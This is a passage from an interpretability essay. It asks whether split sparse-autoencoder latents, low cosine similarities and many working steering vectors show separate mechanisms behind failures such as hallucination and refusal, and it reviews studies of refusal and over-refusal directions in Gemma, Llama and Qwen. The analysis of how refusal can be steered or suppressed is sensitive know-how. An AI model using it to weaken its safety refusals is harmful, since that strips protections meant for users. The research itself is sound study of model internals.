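As before, comparing latents within each topic shows the mistake. The latents for known dates and known names give d and n. Subtracting d from u + d and n from u + n leaves u in both cases, and removing u alone then stops both kinds of invention.

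But the same dictionary could come from a model with two real subtypes. Suppose the model wrote u₁ when it lacked a date and u₂ when it lacked a name, and different components turned these into guesses. The SAE might again produce latents for invented dates and invented names, with the same labels as in the first model, so we could not distinguish the two models by their labels or number of latents. But the subtractions would now give two different directions, and removing one would leave the other kind of hallucination intact.

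### Splits that track real distinctions

There is good reason not to dismiss every split as an artifact. The novel latents that Leask and colleagues found carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. They also cite earlier work by Templeton in which a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. If a small SAE can miss whole topics, it can also miss the difference between two kinds of failure. A single hallucination latent in a small SAE is therefore poor evidence that the model has only one mechanism for hallucination.

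Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a split desirable when it introduces a new conceptual distinction. Their example of an undesirable split is a dictionary with dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. The base64 split seems closer to the desirable kind, because a model can use the difference between letters and digits to predict the next character. Whether GPT-2 or any other model uses such a difference depends on its later layers, which are not part of the standard SAE training objective.

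Braun and colleagues addressed this by training the SAE to keep GPT-2 Small's output close to the original when the SAE's reconstruction was inserted into the model. At a similar level of damage to the model's predictions, an SAE trained the standard way needed about 69 active latents per token, while the new one needed about 28. The standard SAE's latents also pointed in more similar directions, which the researchers took as a sign of more splitting. This suggests that some of the fine distinctions in a standard SAE help to rebuild activations but contribute little to the model's output.

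The new objective let the model reach the same output through different activations in its later layers, and the latents varied a lot between seeds. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a version that also had to reproduce the later layers' activations. It used about 37 latents per token and was much more consistent across seeds. Its latents were still less tightly clustered than the standard ones, but only slightly, with a mean similarity 0.04 lower, compared with 0.17 lower without the added constraint. So some of the apparent reduction in splitting may have come from letting the SAE change the later activations.

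### Checking a split

A researcher who finds separate latents for invented dates and invented names can start by training SAEs of several sizes with several seeds. If most of them divide the cases the same way, the division is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. If one size divides the failure by topic and the next by sentence structure, the division probably comes from the SAE.

However, a stable latent can still reflect a bias in the training objective, because repeating the training removes random variation but not a preference that all the runs share. In the toy case with features A and B, every seed could produce the same "both" latent, since it lowers the penalty each time. The most stable SAEs in the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues used the L1 penalty. At about 62 active latents per token, fewer than 1% of these SAEs' latents were unstable, but the SAEs explained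 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64 active latents.

Description length partly corrects for the preference for narrow latents. In the example with u, d and n, the three general latents are each on half the time and take 3 bits in total to describe, while the four narrow ones take about 3.25. For real SAEs, Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest fixing an acceptable reconstruction error, training SAEs of several sizes that meet it, and choosing the one with the shortest description. When they tried this on images of handwritten digits, very wide, sparse SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and narrow SAEs learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned strokes that could belong to several digits.

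By a rough formula from the same paper, a description with L active latents out of D, and B bits to record each value, takes at most about L(B + log₂ D) bits. Doubling the dictionary size D therefore adds one bit for every active latent. An SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value needs about 1,405 bits per token. If its dictionary doubled, the number of active latents would have to fall to about 62 to keep the description the same length.

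But description length measures how compactly latents summarise the data, and it can favour a split that the model does not make. If the hypothetical model invented mostly dates and rarely names, u and d would be strongly correlated, and a joint latent for invented dates might shorten the description even though the model still had a single mechanism. The criterion is best at removing splits that the data do not support.

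Another option is a nested, or Matryoshka, SAE, in which the first latents must be able to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents, where each smaller dictionary formed the first part of the next. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all three sizes. A general hallucination latent among the first 16,000 would have to work without the later, narrower latents, which should make it harder for those latents to replace or absorb it.

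Peter and Søgaard's nested SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs cut down to the same sizes, but the cut-down ones were more interpretable. They did not test whether nesting prevents splitting, but description length gives some reason to favour a hierarchy. Suppose half of all answers are invented and a quarter of all answers contain an invented date. Encoding "invented date" and "other invention" as separate latents takes about 1.62 bits per answer. Encoding "invented" first, and "date" only when the answer is invented, takes 1.5 bits.

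None of these checks shows what the latents do in the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that most labels come from the texts on which a latent fires, and that such labels can't show what would change if the latent were silent. They therefore removed individual latents and measured the change in the model's output. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they did this with latents whose weights pointed to a particular set of related tokens. At most of the layers they tested, removing such a latent changed the score of its main token far more than removing a comparable latent that fired at the same position did.

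If the two latents represent different failure subtypes, they should also have different effects on the failure itself. If one changes the scores of years and the other the scores of surnames, the topic alone could explain that difference. The researcher needs to test whether removing what the latents share stops both kinds of hallucination, as removing u did in the hypothetical model, or whether each kind depends on something the other lacks.

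Such a test has to remove all of the relevant latents, and a larger dictionary makes this harder. Leask and colleagues ablated up to 50 latents connected with one class of text and measured how much this harmed a probe for that class compared with probes for other classes. The ablation tended to become less selective as the dictionary grew, though not at every step, possibly because the same information is spread over more latents and removing a fixed number leaves more of it behind. If "invented dates" had split into latents for years, months and centuries, ablating only the one for years would leave most invented dates in place, and a researcher could mistake the remaining ones for another subtype.

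## Do nearly perpendicular directions show separate mechanisms?

A low cosine similarity between two directions is weak evidence for two mechanisms. Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular by default, and noisy estimates of a single direction can also have low cosine similarity. A high cosine similarity is much less likely to occur by chance.

Maskey and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.41 between the refusal and over-refusal directions. This is well below 1, so the directions seem to differ. But two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would almost never have a cosine as high as 0.1, so 0.41 also suggests that the directions are related. Which reading is right depends on what cosine we should have expected.

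### Random directions in many dimensions

Let u and v be two unit vectors in d dimensions, each pointing in a random direction. Rotating the whole space changes no angles, so we can rotate it until v lies along the first axis. The cosine u·v is then simply u₁, the first coordinate of u. Its mean is 0, because u and −u are equally likely. Its spread follows from the length of u:

u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² = 1

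All axes are equivalent, so each of these d squares averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, or about 0.016 for d = 4096.

Large cosines are extremely rare. *Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) explains why by cutting the sphere into slices perpendicular to v. The slice at height t is a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − t²), and its size shrinks with roughly the d-th power of that radius. Since (1 − t²)^(d/2) is approximately e^(−dt²/2), almost the whole sphere lies close to t = 0. This gives the bound

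P(|u·v| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−dt²/2)

With d = 4096, the chance that two random directions have a cosine beyond ±0.1 is below 3 in a billion. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) credits the mathematician Borel with a result that describes the same effect in terms of angles. As d grows, the angle's deviation from 90°, in radians and multiplied by √d, approaches a standard normal distribution, so here the angle typically differs from 90° by about one degree.

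Comparing many random directions raises the largest cosine only slightly. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) studied the extreme angles among random vectors in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. The largest cosine between any two of N random vectors in d dimensions is roughly 2√(ln N / d), or about 0.1 for 100,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions.

A cosine of 0.9 therefore needs an explanation, such as a shared mechanism or a flaw common to both estimates, while a cosine of 0.02 does not. The low cosine could come from two separate mechanisms, but also from two directions that reflect chance patterns in the examples and play no part in the failure. A model may even benefit from keeping most of its features nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a model can store exponentially many features by using random, almost perpendicular directions.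 Two features in such a model would have a low cosine even if the same mechanism used both.

### Noise alone can separate two estimates

Suppose a failure has one true direction and shifts the mean activation by a vector μ. A researcher estimates μ twice by difference-in-means, each time with n new positive examples and n new negative examples. If activations vary with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, each mean has a variance of σ²/n per coordinate, and their difference has a variance of 2σ²/n. Over d coordinates, the noise in each estimate has an expected squared length of 2dσ²/n.

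The two noise vectors are independent, so they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to μ. They add almost nothing to the dot product of the two estimates, which stays near ‖μ‖², but they make both estimates longer. This gives

expected cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + 2dσ²/n)

With d = 4096, σ = 1, n = 32 and ‖μ‖ = 16, both ‖μ‖² and the noise term equal 256, so the expected cosine is 0.5. The two estimates are 60° apart even though they estimate the same direction. The cosine rises to 0.8 with 128 examples per class and to 0.97 with 1,024. For a weaker behaviour with ‖μ‖ = 8, the cosine at n = 32 would be only 0.2.

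Good probe accuracy does not rule this out. Each estimate in the example has a cosine of about 0.71 with μ, so it still separates the class means by 0.71 × 16, or about 11 standard deviations. Both estimates would classify new examples almost perfectly, including each other's. A researcher who looked only at the two AUROCs and the cosine of 0.5 might mistake the estimates for two well-measured mechanisms.

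### Shared negatives raise the cosine

Researchers often compare several groups of failures with the same negative examples. The noise in the negative mean then enters both estimates and pushes them the same way, which adds dσ²/n to their dot product:

expected cosine ≈ (‖μ‖² + dσ²/n) / (‖μ‖² + 2dσ²/n)

In the example, the cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But it also rises when the two groups have nothing in common:

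| True situation | Separate negatives | Shared negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Two perpendicular directions | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither group differs from the negatives | 0 | 0.5 |

Geometry explains the last row. Three averages of random examples are about equally far apart, so they form a roughly equilateral triangle. The two estimated directions are the sides that meet at the average of the shared negatives, so the angle between them is about 60°.

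Using ten times as many negatives as positives in each group would lower that 0.5 to about 0.09. But more examples would not remove a systematic difference, such as one in reply length.

### Activations do not fill the space evenly

The figure of 1/√d assumes that vectors are equally likely to point anywhere. Real activations vary much more along some axes than others, which makes large chance cosines more common. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal axis, we can replace d with an effective dimension:

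d_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Suppose half the variance in a 4,096-dimensional space lies evenly along 16 axes and the rest is spread over the others. The effective dimension is then about 64, and the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions is 0.125 instead of 0.016, so a cosine of 0.2 would not be unusual.

Activations may also share a large common component. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives near-perpendicularity for vectors with mean zero, and notes that the result applies to embeddings after their dominant mean is removed. If that mean is as long as a typical deviation from it, two unrelated activations have a cosine of about 0.5. The common component cancels in a difference-in-means direction but still affects cosines between raw activations.

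### Rescaling changes the angle

The earlier sycophancy example used the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If we double the second coordinate of every vector, these become (0.6, 1.6) and (0.8, −1.2), and their cosine changes from 0 to −0.58. The information is the same, because a probe could halve its second weight and give the same scores as before. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that rotations and uniform rescaling preserve cosines between directions, but linear maps in general do not.

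A trained model has definite coordinates, but some of them are arbitrary. In standard dot-product attention, a head compares a query vector from one position with a key vector from another by taking their dot product. If we stretched every query along one axis and shrank every key along it by the same factor, the model would compute the same function, but the cosine between two queries would change. This rescaling does not change the residual stream, so angles measured there stay the same.

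Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one trained model are facts about that model. But they argue that researchers must show the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs before claiming anything more general.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found the same freedom at the output of a language model. The model last takes the dot product of a context vector λ with a vector γ for each word, and the word's probability is proportional to e^(λ·γ). If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, all the probabilities stay the same, but the angles between the word vectors can change. Training therefore does not determine which angles are right, so Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a way to choose a geometry.

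Their proposal starts from concepts that can vary freely of each other, which they call causally separable. Language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that makes such concepts perpendicular. To find one, they assume that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This still leaves d free parameters, and the simplest choice gives

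⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. In effect, the formula divides each principal axis by its spread before measuring the angle, which statisticians call whitening.

Suppose the word vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. This reveals a difference between the vectors if the first axis is a nuisance, but it hides what they have in common if that axis produces the behaviour we care about.

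Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts in a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular, but related concepts, such as verb forms or pairs of languages, had higher values with one another. Adding the male-to-female vector also raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the score of "King" relative to "king".

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, dispute what the near-perpendicular pairs show. They ran the code from a follow-up to Park and colleagues' paper and found the same pattern for nonsense categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus") and for untrained, random word vectors. Even joy and sadness looked perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. When a space has at least as many dimensions as there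 are words, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, so any invented classification would show the same pattern. Real models have more words than dimensions, but directions are still nearly perpendicular by default.

This objection seems right about the near-zero values, but it does not explain the blocks. Some of the blocks may have a simpler cause. The directions for French-to-German and French-to-Spanish both subtract French words, so they should have a positive cosine, just as shared negatives produce one. The test with "queen" and "king" is better evidence than the near-zero values or the blocks, because it measures how a direction changes the output.

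*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the same inner product to language concepts and treats values near zero as a sign that the concepts are approximately separable. If Golechha and colleagues are right, values far from zero are more informative.

The method is also hard to apply to failure subtypes. Park and colleagues do not address the intermediate layers, where researchers usually look for failure directions. They define a concept using pairs of single words, and Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear how sycophancy would fit this definition.

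### Measuring a ceiling and a floor

Researchers can get better reference points for the cosine than 1 and 0 from their own data. To estimate the highest value to expect, they randomly split the examples of one proposed subtype in half, compute a direction from each half, measure the cosine between the two directions, and repeat this over many splits. If the directions for two proposed subtypes have as high a cosine as those from two halves of one subtype, the cosine gives no reason to separate the subtypes. The comparison is fair only if every direction uses the same number of examples and the same arrangement of negatives.

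With separate negatives, split-half cosines can also correct for noise. If they are r_A for one subtype and r_B for the other, then

true cosine ≈ observed cosine / √(r_A r_B)

This works because noise lengthens the estimates without changing their expected dot product. An observed cosine of 0.4 implies a true cosine of about 0.8 if both split-half values are 0.5, but only 0.42 if both are 0.96.

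*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports this kind of ceiling for refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B, each estimated from 32 prompts per class. Directions from repeated samples of the same category had mean cosines between 0.96 and 0.99. Some of these figures are inflated because a few categories had only about 50 prompts, so two random samples of 32 share about 20. But the researchers also drew non-overlapping samples from a pool of nearly 20,000 examples. Directions from these samples had a mean cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the whole pool, which implies about 0.92 between two samples. A separate split-half test also gave 0.92. Noise therefore explains little of the much lower cosines between many categories.

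A direction with a high split-half cosine may not reappear in another dataset. For mistaken refusals of benign prompts, the same paper found a split-half cosine of 0.77, but these directions had a mean cosine of only 0.15 with one built from mistaken refusals in XSTest. Directions for refusing harmful prompts were closer to that XSTest direction, at 0.53. The XSTest direction was built from just 23 mistaken refusals, so noise may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. If the over-refusal direction changes this much between datasets, its low cosine with another direction in one dataset is weak evidence about over-refusal in general.

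Researchers can estimate the floor, the cosine expected by chance, by shuffling labels. Vennemeyer and colleagues plot a random-label baseline for the AUROC of their probes, and the same control works for angles. The researcher pools all the examples, randomly splits them into groups of the original sizes and recomputes the cosine, using one group as shared negatives if the study had them. The shuffled cosines reflect the uneven spread of the activations and the noise from shared negatives, neither of which is included in the 1/√d estimate. If the observed cosine is well above the shuffled ones, the two directions have something in common beyond the design of the study.

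Shuffling the subtype labels while leaving the negatives unchanged tests the proposed division. If random divisions of the failures often give a cosine as low as the observed one, the angle does not support the proposed subtypes.

### Later layers may ignore the angle

A cosine far below the ceiling shows that the model represents different things along the two directions, but a single later component may still turn them into the same failure, even if they are perpendicular. For example, a unit that adds the first two coordinates of its input responds equally to (1, 0) and (0, 1).

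Conversely, nearly parallel directions can affect different units. The directions (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.31) have a cosine of 0.95, but a unit that takes only the second coordinate as input would respond to the second direction and not to the first.

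## If many directions change a behaviour, does each mark a mechanism?

The number of directions that change a behaviour is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms behind it, because later layers can respond in the same way to many different vectors. But similar effects do not show that there is only one mechanism either. Steering adds a vector partway through the computation and bypasses the earlier steps, which may differ from case to case.

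### Vectors that later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a vector's effect on behaviour cannot show that it is the direction the model itself uses. Suppose a researcher adds αv to an activation h. For small α, the model's logits (its scores for each possible next token) change roughly in proportion to α:

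o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here o stands for the logits. The matrix J, known as the Jacobian, gives the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of h. Now take a vector v₀ that the later layers ignore, so that Jv₀ = 0. Such vectors make up the null space of J. Adding v₀ to the steering vector changes nothing:

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

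Suppose activations have three coordinates and the later layers ignore the third. The vectors (1, 2, 0), (1, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −5) then have identical effects. The cosine similarity between the first two is 0.41, and between the last two it is −0.67. A researcher who found these vectors by different methods might count three mechanisms, although the later layers use only the first two coordinates, which are the same in all three.

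It is less clear that real models have a large null space. They have many more logits than activation dimensions, so J may have no null space at all. J also depends on the prompt, and v₀ has to be ignorable on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space by running 200 prompts and counting the directions along which the activations varied noticeably. They found 57 to 63 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen 2.5 3B, and treated the rest as inert.

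However, 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so with one activation per prompt, this method would classify at least 95% of Llama's space as inert, regardless of how later layers used it. Pushing an activation along a direction may also have a large effect even if activations rarely vary along that direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that their estimate matches the null space of J.

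There is also a simpler argument that doesn't use a null space. Suppose we measure a behaviour with a single score, such as the probability of a refusal. A small vector v changes the score by about g·v, where g is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Small vectors with the same g·v therefore have about the same effect on the score, even if they change the output in other ways, so one score cannot identify a vector with thousands of coordinates.

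### Did the steering vectors do anything?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on the same two models with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed a difference-in-means vector v for each trait from 50 pairs of prompts, steered at the middle layer and scored the outputs with classifiers. They compared steering vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated an absolute value below 0.2 as negligible.

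Adding a random perpendicular vector to v made little difference to the scores. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. But the added vectors had length 1, while v was an unscaled difference of means. If v was much longer than 1, the sum pointed almost the same way as v, so we should expect a small d.

Other versions of the test gave less uniform results. With 50 random vectors per trait, the mean absolute d exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a comparison across prompt types, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these high values to greater variance in the classifier scores, but greater variance would normally lower d, because d is divided by the standard deviation.

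Their most surprising result comes from comparing v with the first principal component of the activations, the axis along which the activations vary most. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, the cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe these two vectors as nearly opposite, although the angle between them is about 123°.

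Two vectors can have equal effects because both work or because neither does much. To tell which, we need to compare their scores with the score without steering, but the paper reports no such comparison for this test. A separate sweep over steering strengths includes unsteered outputs, at strength zero, but not the principal component. The paper also gives no effect size for steering against not steering. We cannot assume that the vectors work, because Joschka Braun (2026) found in a thesis on steering that the effects vary between samples and are unreliable for many behaviours.

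The arbitrary signs of principal components also give a reason to suspect weak effects. The method could just as well have returned the opposite of each vector, and if a component strongly raised a trait, its opposite should lower it. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not mention choosing the signs to match v's effect. If they didn't, all ten signs would be right by luck only about once in a thousand times. Small effects would explain the ten small values of d much more easily.

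The logits provide a more direct test of the null-space argument. When Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Qwen with v, its logits moved by a distance of 44 to 113, depending on the trait. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 41 to 118, so the later layers did not cancel its effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this extra movement was smaller than the distance between steering with v and steering with a random vector of the same length. This is expected from the geometry. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length to v changes the steering vector by ‖v‖, while replacing v with a random vector, which is nearly perpendicular to v, changes it by about √2‖v‖. The ratio of the two distances should therefore be about 0.71 even if the later layers respond equally to every direction, and Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73.

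Llama's ratios were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, mainly because v moved its logits more than a perpendicular vector did. For formality, v moved them by 119 and the perpendicular vector moved them by 64. By Pythagoras, the distance between steering with v and steering with a random vector should be about 135, and the measured distance was 137.

These experiments therefore give little support for a large null space. But the argument from a single score still holds, and it is enough to show that successful steering does not identify the model's own direction.

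### Eight hundred perpendicular coding vectors

An informal experiment in 2024 found many more directions with similar effects in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. The researcher began with a vector of length 7 that made the model reply in Python when added at layer 8, then trained a perpendicular vector that produced similar activations at layer 16. The researcher repeated this, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and found more than 800 vectors that made the model write code.

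One possible explanation is that the model has a single true code direction, u, and each vector contains a little of it. We can test this by scaling the n perpendicular vectors to unit length and calling them e₁ to e_n. Their cosines with u are the coordinates of u along n perpendicular axes, so

(u·e₁)² + (u·e₂)² + … + (u·e_n)² ≤ 1

With 800 vectors, the average squared cosine is at most 1/800, so the root-mean-square cosine is at most 0.035. This is not much more than the 0.022 we'd expect from random directions in this space.

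The new vectors' length, about 20, partly made up for this. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, the model stopped writing code. A vector of length 20 whose cosine with u is 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along u, but a random vector of length 20 typically has a component of 0.44. The explanation therefore works only if a component of 0.7 reliably produces code and one of 0.44 usually does not, which is possible, although the two values are close.

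Averaging the vectors is a harder test. If 20 vectors each have a component of 0.7 along u, their average does too, while the parts unrelated to u shrink. The average should therefore still produce code, but when the researcher tried it, the model gave its ordinary reply.

The average of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 has a length of only 20/√20, or about 4.5. When the researcher scaled such averages back up to the original length, the model wrote code again. So the vectors can be combined, but the effect seems to depend on the length of the combined vector as well as its component along any one direction.

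Someone who reran the code found a better explanation in the later layers. They added different coding vectors at layer 8 while the model processed an unrelated question about feeding a cat, then compared the activations at layer 16. These activations were nearly parallel, whereas those produced by random vectors had low cosine similarities. The layers in between are nonlinear, so they can turn perpendicular inputs into nearly parallel outputs. The training procedure had rewarded this convergence on the training prompt, but the rerun also found it on the cat question.

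This makes 800 separate coding mechanisms implausible. The researcher did not check whether these vectors appear in the model's activations when it writes code without steering, so the model may not use most of them. Another suggestion is that each vector promotes a single token common in code, and the model then continues in the same style. The vectors would then represent different things but lead to the same behaviour.

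Steering vectors can produce similar results without converging on one direction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for reasoning models, one layer at a time, and vectors at many layers performed about equally well. But the changes made by early-layer vectors spread out as they passed through the model and became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers.

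### Eleven kinds of refusal

An optimiser produced the coding vectors, whereas researchers usually derive failure subtypes from groups of examples. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) is the fullest case of the second approach. The split-half comparisons showed that its directions were stable within each category, so we can ask what differences between categories mean.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories in Gemma 2 9B. Six concern safety, content policy or professional advice. Four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks or treat the model as human. The last is labelled "over-refusal", but the researchers seem to have built its direction from unsafe XSTest prompts that the model rightly refused. A separate direction they built from mistaken refusals had a cosine of only about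 0.1 with the main refusal direction and was not among the 11 they steered with.

The cosines between categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and policy and one for the four other kinds of unsuitable request. If each direction were the sum of one shared component and an unrelated part of its own, two directions with a cosine of 0.5 would each have a cosine of about 0.7 with the shared component. A common refusal direction is therefore much easier to reconcile with these results than a common code direction was with 800 perpendicular vectors. But one shared component cannot explain the whole pattern, because some pairs are nearly perpendicular.

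The source of the prompts probably contributes to the pattern too. The safety direction from the dataset CoCoNot had a mean cosine of 0.64 with the directions for the four non-safety categories, which also come from CoCoNot. The mean was only 0.24 for the safety direction from another dataset, WildGuardMix.

The researchers then steered the model towards refusal along each direction, using 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. At the highest strength, 100, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the benign ones for every direction. Rates this high leave little room for the directions to differ, so the lower strengths are more informative. The table gives the percentages of harmful and benign prompts refused for four of the directions.

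| Direction | Strength 30: harmful / benign | Strength 60: harmful / benign |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 98 / 65 | 100 / 100 |
| Help with crimes | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
| Treating the model as human | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 |
| Needing abilities it lacks | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 |

At equal strength, the two safety directions caused many more refusals of benign prompts than the other two did. But the other two produced about the same refusal rates at strength 60 as the safety directions did at 30. We would expect this if all four affected the same mechanism by different amounts.

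The exact figures may be unreliable. The researchers chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group, yet at the lowest steering strength Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of the benign prompts. Steering towards refusal should not have halved these refusals, so the published tables may mix different test sets.

The directions differed more clearly in the kind of refusal they produced. A language model sorted 25 steered replies per direction by the reason they gave. When Gemma was steered along the directions for requests that treat the model as human and requests that need abilities it lacks, all of its replies cited its own limits. Along the direction for incomplete requests, 76% said the request was unclear, even though the prompts were ordinary harmful requests. The safety directions mostly led to safety reasons. The match between direction and reason was looser in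 the other two models. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced safety reasons, in 48% of replies.

These styles resemble the topic unit in the toy network, which changed the wording of a refusal but not whether the network refused. Each direction may combine a shared push towards refusal with information about what to say.

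### Shared latents and different topics

The researchers looked for the common part using sparse autoencoders with 16,384 latents at three layers. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often each one fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, and kept the top 1,000. They report that 878 to 893 latents, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists. This cannot be right, because any latent in all 11 lists is also shared by every pair of lists, and their tables include pairs that share only 787, 767 and 731 latents at the three layers.

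The corrected overlap is still large, but it may overstate how much of the mechanism the categories share. Ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of benign prompts, which makes their rankings more alike. A list of 1,000 latents may also include many that barely distinguish refusals from other replies.

A more selective test used only the top ten latents for each category. Steering Gemma along the average of their directions made it refuse more harmful and benign prompts, while steering with random latents had much weaker effects. Besides the shared latents, the researchers found others specific to a style or domain, such as legal disclaimers. They conclude that the refusal directions are different mixtures of a common core and these specialised latents.

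That seems plausible, although the labels are weak evidence of what the core does. GPT-4 labelled one latent as requests for harmful public communications when given examples from all the datasets, but as requests for unsupported media when given only CoCoNot requests beyond the model's abilities. A latent like this could be part of a general refusal mechanism, or it could respond to something else the prompts have in common.

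Differences in topic could also have produced the different directions. To check, the researchers had a language model assign the prompts to 18 subject areas. Every category covered many areas, and no area made up more than 12% of all the prompts. The categories therefore don't each correspond to a single topic, but they could still contain the same topics in different proportions.

In another test, they rewrote the prompts used to derive a direction, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal, and then steered with the new direction. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of replies that cited its limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites shifted only four to seven replies out of 50 toward the intended kind of refusal, and the remaining two had no such effect. So the kind of refusal can change while the topic stays the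 same, but only one of the six rewrites shows this clearly.

### Concept cones and steering dimensionality

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) that found several independent directions for refusal, forming what they call concept cones. In geometry, a cone contains every combination of its members with non-negative weights, so if directions a and b belong to a refusal cone, a + b and 2a + b do too.

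In a cone, a and b each work alone, whereas in the null-space argument v₀ does nothing and v + v₀ works only because of v. But a and b can still work through a single mechanism, like the unit that added two coordinates and so responded equally to (1, 0) and (0, 1). That unit's gradient points along (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each direction, so both have a large component along the one direction the unit responds to.

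In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ask how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions needed to reliably induce and suppress that behaviour. Adding dimensions should improve control up to that number, after which the gains should level off. A response counts as a success only if it is also coherent.

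They applied this to Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, with subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions. One dimension was enough for refusals that come from safety training, but even five were not enough for what they call refusal in general contexts, such as under an instruction to refuse every request.

Wang and colleagues also report that several distinct directions gave comparable control over safety refusals, which they see as consistent with the concept cones. They extracted the directions with K-means clustering, singular value decomposition (SVD) and principal component analysis (PCA). K-means with a single cluster gives the mean difference. SVD and PCA both find the main axis of the differences, but only PCA subtracts their mean first, so the SVD axis will often lie close to that mean. All three methods worked in Qwen, but only K-means and SVD worked in Llama. The paper gives no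 cosines between the directions, so the two that worked in Llama may have been almost the same direction.

The contrast between one dimension and more than five is also hard to interpret, because the researchers built the two kinds of subspace differently. For safety refusals, they compared activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, just before the model replies. For general refusals, they compared activations at the end of complete replies to the same question, one refusing and one helpful. The differences between these replies may reflect the wording of a refusal more than its cause, because the model has already written its answer. Following an instruction to refuse may also be a different behaviour from refusing a dangerous request.

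*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* and Wang and colleagues both report results suggesting that an intervention built to suppress one kind of refusal can leave other kinds largely in place. This is evidence against a single direction on which every refusal depends. The different kinds could still share a later stage, because several inputs might each be able to activate it alone.

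### One bottleneck, one source or two

Such a stage would be a bottleneck that every refusal passes through. It would explain why many directions can have similar effects, but the signals that reach it could still come from one mechanism or several.

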